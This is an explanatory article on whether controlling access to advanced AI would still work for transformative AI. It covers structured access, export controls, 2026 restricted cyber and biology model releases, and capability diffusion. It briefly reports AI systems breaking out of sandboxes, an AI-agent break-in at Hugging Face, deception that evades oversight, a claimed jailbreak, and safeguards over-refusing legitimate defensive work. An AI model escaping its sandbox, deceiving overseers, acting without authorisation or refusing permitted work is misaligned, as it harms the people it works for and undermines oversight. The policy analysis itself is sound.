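# Would transformative AI differ structurally from today's dual-use AI, and would controlling access to it still work?

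## What controlling access to AI means and what it depends on

Controlling access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deciding who may use it, for what purposes and on what terms. The companies that build the most capable systems usually make those decisions. They keep the systems on their own servers, let customers send requests over the internet, and can refuse a request or close an account. Policymakers assume this arrangement when they ask a small number of developers to test their models before release and to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. The arrangement fits the large models of the 2020s fairly well. It might fit badly if AI became powerful enough to change society as deeply as farming and industry did, because such AI could be cheaper to build, spread faster, or do damage without any outside user.

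Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of simple calculations. The numbers that the network uses in those calculations are called its weights. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them over huge quantities of text and other data until the outputs become useful. The finished model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, copy it, or change its behaviour by training it further.

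Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations on numbers with a fractional part, used to train a model. Inference compute is the calculation needed to run the finished model each time someone uses it. The difference matters for controlling access because a developer may need a data centre for months to train a leading model, whereas a thief who copies the weights pays only for inference. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains once on broad data and that people then adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

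### Transformative AI

The usual definition of "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It defines the term as AI that sets off a change in society at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because applying this definition takes a lot of judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop another technology that drives the change. It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could drive the change itself, for instance as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weaponry.

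Under this definition, an AI system can be transformative without being conscious or having all-round ability. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that speeds up science by analysing scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, though it may lack many other human abilities. His colleague Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that readers have often missed the point of the definition.

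In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found the existing definitions ambiguous and drew on economic history for a firmer one. They argue that transformative technologies all cause practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. They distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. Transformative AI would alter most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's definition matches the radical level.

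Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that no single technology has clearly brought about radical change alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have done it, and AI is more a method for producing such a cluster than a single technology. They think one human-level system could be enough to bring about radical change, but so could many separate services that together cover most economically relevant work. A developer can restrict access to a model, but it is much less clear where access could be controlled if the transformation came from many services with different owners.

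### Dual use, and a definition that the US government dropped

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Export officials use the term more narrowly, for goods with civilian and military applications, such as the sensors, lasers and avionics covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that advanced AI models resemble such goods. A US executive order of June 2026 treats these models as potential dual-use tools. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that people can use an AI system directly for good or bad purposes, and can also modify a system whose makers meant it only for good.

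President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of its data from other parts), has at least tens of billions of parameters (in effect, weights), and is useful across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order's examples were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control or oversight through deception. A model with technical safeguards could still meet the definition, so the definition depended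 on what the weights could do rather than on what the interface allowed.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, his Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs officials to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities.

The 2023 wording no longer has legal force, but its weakness is still relevant. It describes a danger but also the sort of machine that seemed likely to pose it in 2023, so an equally dangerous system with one billion parameters would have fallen outside the definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "governance misspecification" for cases in which a legal category stops tracking what lawmakers cared about. Its example is the 1990s US export threshold for "high-performance computers", which began at 195 million theoretical operations per second.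 Officials had to raise the figure six times within a decade, and adversaries got the computing power they wanted anyway.

### Fissile material, DNA and encryption

Governments and industries have tried to control dual-use technologies before, with very different results. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation report, examines nuclear technology and encryption products, among other cases, and Shevlane discusses DNA synthesis laboratories. These technologies differ from one another and from AI models in four properties.

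| | Fissile material | DNA synthesis | Encryption software | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs scarce? | Yes | Less and less, as machines spread | No | Yes for training a frontier model, much less so for running a finished one |
| Is it easy to copy? | No, though weapon designs can leak | The sequence is; the molecule needs a machine | Yes | Yes for anyone who holds the weights |
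| Can a supplier recall it? | In part: material is traceable and states can give it up | Not after delivery, but the supplier can refuse the next order | No | Access to a hosted model, yes; a downloaded copy, no |
| Can a supplier tell harmful use from harmless? | In part, through inspection | In part, by screening orders | Hardly | In part, if the developer can see the requests |

Nuclear control owes much of its success to the scarcity of fissile material. Dozens of states could have made or acquired nuclear weapons, but by Vermeer's count ten did, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. Secret knowledge was harder to control, because a leak could not be reversed and a dedicated research programme could reach the same result independently. Non-proliferation efforts therefore concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems. *The Nuclear Analogy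 in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this history for AI, several of which compare advanced computer chips to fissile material. Critics of the analogy argue that AI is digital and difficult to detect, that non-state actors do much of the research, and that AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison worthwhile, because it is useful to learn that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would probably fail for AI.

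The history of encryption is much less encouraging. For about two decades, the US government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones. Vermeer judges that the restrictions very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users got it anyway, and these may have been the users security agencies worried about most. There is some evidence that US software firms lost market share to foreign competitors. Engineers also built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards to satisfy the rules, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes caused by those options. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any mechanism that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

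That conclusion is a strong objection to restricting copies that people already hold. It is a weaker objection to hosting, because a hosted model stays in the developer's data centre and so has some of the properties of a physical asset. DNA synthesis is a better parallel for hosting. Some laboratories print DNA sequences as a service and need to screen the orders, and their customers receive the molecule without ever handling the printer. Shevlane notes that as the printers become more widely available, there are calls for manufacturers to fit them with hardware locks. A lock on a machine in the customer's own laboratory is surely weaker protection than a printing service that can refuse the order.

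### Structured access

Shevlane calls the hosted arrangement, and the principles behind it, structured access. Structured access controls how a user interacts with an AI system in a way that keeps them from using it harmfully and from altering or rebuilding it to get around the restrictions.

Shevlane begins by observing that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share the weights of a language model. On the right computer, they can also use the weights to write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts by political leaning. A developer can separate the two, letting people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to make another. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

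The developer then needs two sets of controls, one on use and one on modification and reproduction. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how. Some are built into the software, such as a second model that filters the first one's outputs, and others are procedural. A developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. But a customer with the weights and the training code can undo the software controls by retraining, and can pass the system on to people the developer never vetted. Controls on modification and reproduction are meant to prevent this. The developer withholds the weights and code, defends the servers against theft, and may cap the number of queries so that nobody can collect enough outputs to train an imitation (distillation).

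Both sets of controls work far better in the cloud, where the developer can monitor how people use the model, change the rules, block violators, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be unsafe. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane presents the power to withdraw abilities as a partial answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects become clear only when it is too late to reverse them. With a local copy, the developer can't monitor use or enforce rules. Researchers have developed some technical protections for local copies: distilling a model into a smaller one to conceal its structure, adding weights that ruin performance if anyone tampers with them, and encrypting models so that they work well only with a secret key. Shevlane still considers local deployment hard to control and would reserve it for cases like self-driving cars, which can't rely on a connection.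 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the same loss of control for current models: once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer monitor that copy, limit its rate of use, revoke access or update its safeguards.

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020 through a web page and a programming interface. OpenAI allowed some uses (extracting keywords from a passage), forbade others (spam), and judged the rest case by case. Outside companies could build products on the model with OpenAI's approval. For example, a company might offer a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, by placing each user's question after a few sample exchanges in which the bot declined other subjects. If the company later loosened this limit, OpenAI could in principle notice from the text it received. Shevlane does not count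 the earlier GPT-2 as structured access because OpenAI published it as files, even though it at first published only the smaller and weaker versions.

He thinks selective disclosure, which means publishing only part of a technology, cannot limit AI to good uses. It works for facts, because a state can reveal one number and conceal another. But software is "how-to" information with many applications, and no portion of it enables only the good ones. A user either knows too little to run the system or knows enough to do anything with it. Microsoft's researchers had this problem with their chatbot DialoGPT in 2019. They worried about offensive outputs, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could therefore get nothing out of it, or could find substitute code online and get everything. The developer also cannot take back disclosed information,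 and the people who receive it can pass it on.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developers. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that giving everyone a copy of the technology lets each person use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it. Gomes (2026) raises a safety objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that restricting access without offering a governed alternative may push use into unsupervised settings. Gomes adds that such restriction would deepen the disadvantage of countries in the Global South that lack their own computing infrastructure. How much the shift to unsupervised settings matters depends on whether people whom a developer turns away can find something nearly as good elsewhere.

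### The four conditions

Other such facts come to light if one asks how each of Shevlane's controls could fail. Vetting customers achieves little if a rejected customer can build an equal system or buy one from a less careful firm. It also achieves little if the capability slips out through theft, publication or imitation. Tests before release protect nobody from abilities that the system acquires afterwards. And the controls at the interface all face the customers, so they do not restrain the developer's own staff, or the system itself. Access control therefore needs four things to be true:

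1. Few actors can build the system.
2. Its developer can keep the capability while others use it.
3. What testers examine before release is what users get.
4. The danger comes from outside users.

The division into four conditions is this reference's own. Present models only partly meet each of them. BigScience, a research collaboration rather than a large AI company, built the language model BLOOM and put its weights, data and code online under a licence with use restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places BLOOM near the open end of a range that starts with fully private models. Developers also do not always try to keep the capability to themselves. Meta's licence for its open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) forbade military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

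Testing was already a less reliable guide to how a model would behave in use with GPT-3, because OpenAI came to let customers train it further on their own data. A finished model can also gain ability from extra computation or better tools. Danger doesn't always come from malicious users, either. DialoGPT could produce the outputs that troubled its developers without one, and Executive Order 14110 listed deception by the model as one of three hazards.

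None of this has made access control useless, so the question about transformative AI is largely whether each condition would hold more or less firmly than it does now. The difference could become one of kind rather than degree if a condition failed completely. For example, Vermeer thinks effective control of the physical assets might be impossible if people could easily create dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

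### Three ways in which future AI could differ

Architecture is how a system is built and how it learns. Most current safeguards assume one large model that changes little after training. A system that kept learning from its users, or a loose collection of specialised services, would have to be tested and guarded differently.

Diffusion is the spread of the ability to build, obtain or run a given AI capability. It differs from adoption, which is the spread of everyday use. Structured access is meant to allow adoption without diffusion, since a hosted model can have a vast number of users who could not run it without the developer. The reverse happened with encryption in the 1990s, when determined users could get strong products despite export rules, but those rules slowed ordinary use inside the United States. High adoption of an AI service is therefore poor evidence that its developer has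 lost control of it, and a service can be unsafe even if few people use it.

A system's capability profile is the set of things it does well. Karnofsky's definition allows for AI that transforms the world through its abilities in a few domains while remaining mediocre in others. Such a system might not resemble the broad models that Executive Order 14110 described.

These differences could arrive separately. Cheaper chips could speed up the spread of AI without any change in architecture, and a company could discover a radically new architecture and keep it to itself for years.

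## How access to the most capable models was restricted in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let any paying customer use most of their best models' capabilities but limited the rest, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, to customers they had vetted. The US government intervened twice in June, first with a binding order to Anthropic and two weeks later with a request to OpenAI.

### How the restrictions work

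Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's classifiers (programs that check requests) block most biology research and high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points) and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). A different Claude model answers the blocked requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

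Customers on any paid plan can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which since 6 October has offered three tiers of access instead of one. Each approval covers one organisation and only the uses described in its application, according to Anthropic's email to a successful applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The entry requirements for OpenAI's own programme, Daybreak, include identity checks, legal attestations and, for individual accounts since 1 September, a hardware security key, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

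Daybreak has two tiers because OpenAI restricts requests both outside the model and within it. External safeguards screen ordinary requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2026. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes these safeguards. Sol itself still refuses many requests, so the upper tier, Daybreak Red, offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less. OpenAI compared the three setups on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the external safeguards therefore made almost no difference on these requests, though OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to incidents.

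The restricted model was not much more skilled than the public one. In four other OpenAI tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol in two and worse in two. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports similar results. With its safeguards switched off, the generally available Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted partners could use. A public model can evidently have nearly all the capabilities that its developer is withholding, in which case protection depends on the public model's safeguards.

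Both companies monitor the customers they approve. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Some businesses have agreements that Anthropic will store none of their data. For them, it is preparing automated checks that run on data held in their own infrastructure. OpenAI also lets consultancies and security firms, such as Accenture and CrowdStrike, use Daybreak models in their work for clients. The clients never get access to the models, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

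Anthropic also reserves the right to revoke or narrow approval if a customer goes beyond the approved uses. Some activities stay off limits even for approved customers because they have little or no legitimate defensive use. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives ransomware and mass data theft as examples.

### Project Glasswing and GPT-Rosalind

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. The model had already found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Willison, 2026), possibly to people not committed to using them safely. The company wanted defenders to find and repair the flaws first.

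Anthropic gave them that head start through a scheme described in *Project Glasswing*. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, by 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations.

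Mythos Preview is strong in cybersecurity, although Anthropic did not build it as a hacking tool. Anthropic attributes this strength to the model's general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complex code can also find flaws in it. This makes the dangerous ability hard to leave out of a good programming model, which is one reason Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos Preview and what they can request.

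OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model it launched on 16 April, by restricting the entire model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among the first customers. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research or working to improve human health, and to have strong security. Researchers were warning at the time that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, but it continued to vet applicants.

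On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, which it considered too disruptive for any existing safeguards, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that new safeguards prevented ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

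### The export-control order of 12 June

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that both new models were now subject to export controls. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they covered even Anthropic employees who were not US citizens.

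An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had got around the model's safeguards. Anthropic, however, said in a public statement summarised by the law firm Greenberg Traurig that the concern was a possible way around Fable 5's limits on tasks such as identifying software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Neither account is enough to show how serious the weakness was.

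Export-control law gave the government binding authority that it otherwise lacked. President Trump's AI executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. According to the official, the administration turned to export controls after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Greenberg Traurig considers this the first known time the United States has used export-control authority this way.

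But the law was written for dual-use goods and fits an online service badly. An exporter of lasers ships a known item to a known buyer, but when someone in Paris sends Claude a question, the model stays in its data centre and only text crosses the border. The order also divided users by nationality, whereas Anthropic vets customers by their organisation and its work, and an approved American company may well employ foreigners.

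Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer that Friday night to make sure it complied with Lutnick's order. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic presumably had no quick and reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals. Its other models stayed available.

The episode shows how completely access to a hosted model can be controlled. One letter ended everyone's access to two models, including that of US customers whom the government did not want to exclude.

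The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview, and Techzine found that at least some Glasswing partners had kept access to it, although not every European participant benefited from this exception. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with official approval. By 1 September, Fable 5.1 was generally available, but Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

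### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the model's abilities. It also said it had told the government which partners were taking part.

Accounts differ on how much control the administration had over the list. Bloomberg reported that officials were approving access customer by customer during the preview. The Next Web (2026), which relays that report, says this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's own statement is weaker. It leaves open whether officials could remove a name from the list, since a company can tell officials who its partners are without giving them a veto.

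According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", and that it had accepted a short-term step as the best path to wider availability within weeks. It was also working with the administration on a repeatable procedure for later releases. OpenAI released Sol to the public in July.

### GPT-6 Astra and the autumn releases

OpenAI's next leading model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it received this rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI published this assessment on 1 September and released Astra broadly two days later, with stronger protections described in *Safety overview* (2026). It gave only a small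 group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might sometimes block legitimate work.

On 5 November, OpenAI widened the gap between restricted and public models by introducing GPT-6 Cyber, which it says outperforms the public model, Astra, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. The two models therefore differ in skill as well as in what they refuse. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that these customers come from Daybreak Red, and that the new safeguards include extra identity checks and more frequent automatic reports to OpenAI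 when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

Anthropic was meanwhile loosening some of its restrictions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Business customers outside the verification programme can now have Mythos 5.2 scan their code for flaws through a product called Claude Security. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for Mythos Preview in April to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

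### Objections to the restrictions

Security professionals complain that the safeguards hinder them more than they hinder attackers. By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates on leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The best-known case followed a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The people responding to the incident were unable to use frontier models, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Some researchers say even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage, since attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

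Developers have responded by giving more defenders access. Goller thinks that Daybreak Blue closes the gap that the Hugging Face responders faced, and Anthropic has extended its verification programme to Mythos-class models. This probably helps security firms that apply in advance, but it does much less for an organisation that has never needed such access until it discovers an intruder in its network. The argument about attackers who use open-weight models is harder to answer, because its strength depends on how capable those models are, which no vetting scheme can change.

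If the government helps choose customers, officials could also favour friendly companies or punish others, and in June they had the means to do so. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as unsafe for official use when the Commerce Department treated its models as too dangerous for foreigners to use. This doesn't show that the Commerce Department's order was a pretext. The administration had a security reason, and a state can reasonably worry about a model that can break into well-protected systems. But outsiders can't easily check that reason, because the government has not set it out in detail in writing.

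The companies also have a great deal of discretion over who gets access. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which already dominate much of computing. These firms could start repairing their products while competitors outside the project waited. Organisations that want GPT-Rosalind fill in a form, which a member of OpenAI's staff reviews, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. A private company therefore decides who may use a powerful scientific tool, though it may decide carefully and fairly.

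Defenders of the programmes can point out that people without access also benefit, since a repaired flaw in Linux or a web browser protects everyone who uses the software. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and OpenAI says it patches open-source code free of charge. This is a good answer to the complaint that only large firms gain, but it does not address the complaint about who decides on access.

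The June order is a poor model for the outside rule-setting that Shevlane proposed, because it added a second gatekeeper without making the first more accountable. Published criteria applied by an outside body would be closer to his proposal. For now, developers' discretion covers a fairly narrow set of abilities, and Fable's users get the rest of the model. That discretion would matter far more if developers withheld something like the ability to do scientific research without human help, which is one of Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI.

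### The four conditions in 2026

The restrictions worked because few actors could build such models. Two companies held all the models in these cases, so the Commerce Department needed to write only one letter, and OpenAI could describe its first users to officials as a small group. But the restrictions on whole models were mostly temporary. Anthropic released a public model of the same class nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI planned from the start to end Sol's preview within weeks. Both companies expected rivals or attackers to acquire similar abilities. How much defenders gain from a head start depends on how soon open-weight models catch up.

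The second condition held in that customers received answers and never the weights. But the companies put most of the restricted abilities into models that anyone could use, and relied on safeguards to stop users from reaching those abilities. If the claim about the jailbreak was correct, users could get more from the released model than Anthropic intended, so the third condition was weaker than it looked. On the fourth condition, Axios reported that OpenAI designed its additional safety work on Astra to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself as well as to stop malicious users.

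## How fast AI capabilities spread from one developer to many

A developer that wants to match the restricted models of 2026 can train an equally capable model from scratch. It can also avoid most of that work by starting from published weights, imitating a rival's outputs, or stealing a rival's weights. Training from scratch is usually the slowest method, but it remains possible even when the others are unavailable, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls every year.

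### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this fall in cost in two steps. The function *H* gives the number of operations that an investment *i* in training compute buys, which depends on the hardware. The function *A* gives the performance that those operations produce, which depends on the algorithms. Performance is therefore *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). Both functions rise as chips and training methods improve, so the same investment yields a better model each year. The paper calls the combined relationship compute efficiency.

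Rising compute efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, which benefits the richest developer as much as anyone.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, follow three kinds of actor through repeated improvements. A large investor is the first to train a model with some new ability, which they call Capability X. Later, a secondary actor, such as a company that builds AI into its own products, can afford to train a model with X, and eventually so can a research group or an individual. By then the large investor has developed newer abilities that the others lack. A developer can therefore keep its lead indefinitely and still lose control of X, so the lead offers little protection if X is the dangerous ability.

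How much a developer's lead is worth depends on the task. Handwritten digit recognition reached over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment could add almost nothing, so smaller actors caught up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Steeply diminishing returns have a similar effect. In algorithmic trading, by contrast, a tiny speed advantage can decide who makes the money, so a leader can keep winning with a barely better system. Leaders also do well when an ability appears suddenly at some scale, because for a while nobody else has it. A company may also stay dominant after losing its technical lead, because its customers have built their work around its products.

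A leading developer could use its better models to protect people against weaker models that have spread, for example by finding software flaws first. This may fail where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone shares improvements in efficiency, and that actors can use only the AI models they train themselves. In reality, large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret, which widens the gap. But some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can skip the training.

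### The argument that cheap and expensive models converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if their spending keeps growing exponentially. They start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that predict a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from its training compute. They use the formula *L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7, where *L* is loss and *C* is training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute can bring loss below 1.7, and halving the part above 1.7 takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

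They then compare a leader with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold annually, compared with about 3.9-fold for the meek developer. The ratio of their effective compute grows without bound, but both developers approach the same limit on performance, and eventually the leader has almost nothing left to gain.

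In their formula, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, is still about 0.09 after ten years, and falls to about 0.01 after twenty. That is slow convergence for policy purposes. Starting from the same $1,000, the leader would be spending about $340 million on a run in year ten and more than $100 trillion in year twenty, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Spending can't grow that fast for so long, but this limit wouldn't preserve the leader's advantage, because a leader that stops raising its spending loses the only thing that set it apart.

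The evidence is better for the cost of running models than for the cost of training them. Using a public leaderboard, Gundlach and his co-authors compared the best model overall with the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap between them on a test of knowledge and reasoning narrowed quickly. They had no good data on training budgets, so they used parameter count as a rough substitute, and on that measure the gap was constant or even growing. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a plain-language brief on the argument, calls the data suggestive but sparse. A cheap model that performs well also doesn't show that a poor developer could have built it, since a rich one may have trained a larger model and then shrunk it.

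The argument is weakest where training departs from imitating human text. A fixed body of text contains only so much to learn, but developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and on data that other models generate. There may be no comparable limit to what models can learn in these ways. Gundlach and his co-authors say they are uncertain whether their model holds in such cases.

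### Which abilities converge

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same group, finds that whether the gap between leader and follower closes depends on how one measures ability. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the gap eventually shrinks to nothing and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never makes the score worse, because both developers' scores approach the same limit.

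When performance is measured on a scale without an upper limit, the gap between leader and follower usually persists or grows. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows as *b*^*t* and the follower's as *a*^*t*, with *b* larger than *a*. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap grows without limit, in proportion to *t*(log *b* − log *a*). If performance rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm, the gap stays constant at log(log *b* / log *a*). Under a mild technical condition, the gap closes only for measures that grow even more slowly than this already very slow rate.

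The same ability can be measured on a scale that has a ceiling and on one that doesn't. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the poorest user has caught up with the richest in how often their program beats the best human. But more compute may keep improving a program's rating against other chess programs for a long time. Similarly, two programming models may both learn to finish nearly all one-hour tasks, while the one with more compute can handle far longer tasks. If a task consists of many steps, and each fails with a small probability *ε*, the longest task that a model can complete at a given success rate is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*. Both developers' error rates approach zero, but the leader's is lower by a growing factor, so the ratio between the longest tasks their models can complete also grows.

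For dangerous abilities, then, much depends on whether the harm comes from reaching a fixed threshold of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. A model that can reliably do such a thing is dangerous whether or not a better one exists, and their mathematics implies that the ability will eventually reach small developers. Other quantities, such as the number of targets someone can attack or the speed of an attack, have no obvious limit.

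Two of Karnofsky's three tests for transformative AI set fixed levels of capability: doing everything human scientists do, and doing most jobs at about the cost of employing people. By this reasoning, AI that passed them would eventually spread to other developers, even if the first developer stayed ahead. His third test includes autonomous weapons, where success depends on the opponent's strength, so a lead might last much longer.

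None of this establishes when the capability gap will close. Even on a measure where it eventually closes, it widens first, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that convergence may take a long time.

### What falling costs do to a billion-dollar training run

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model with a dangerous ability, and many companies and criminal groups could raise $10 million. The cost must fall by a factor of 100 before they could afford to train a similar model. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes ln 100 / ln *r* years.

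| Yearly fall in cost | Time until the run costs $10 million | Cost after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | $690 million |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | $550 million |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | $400 million |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | $260 million |

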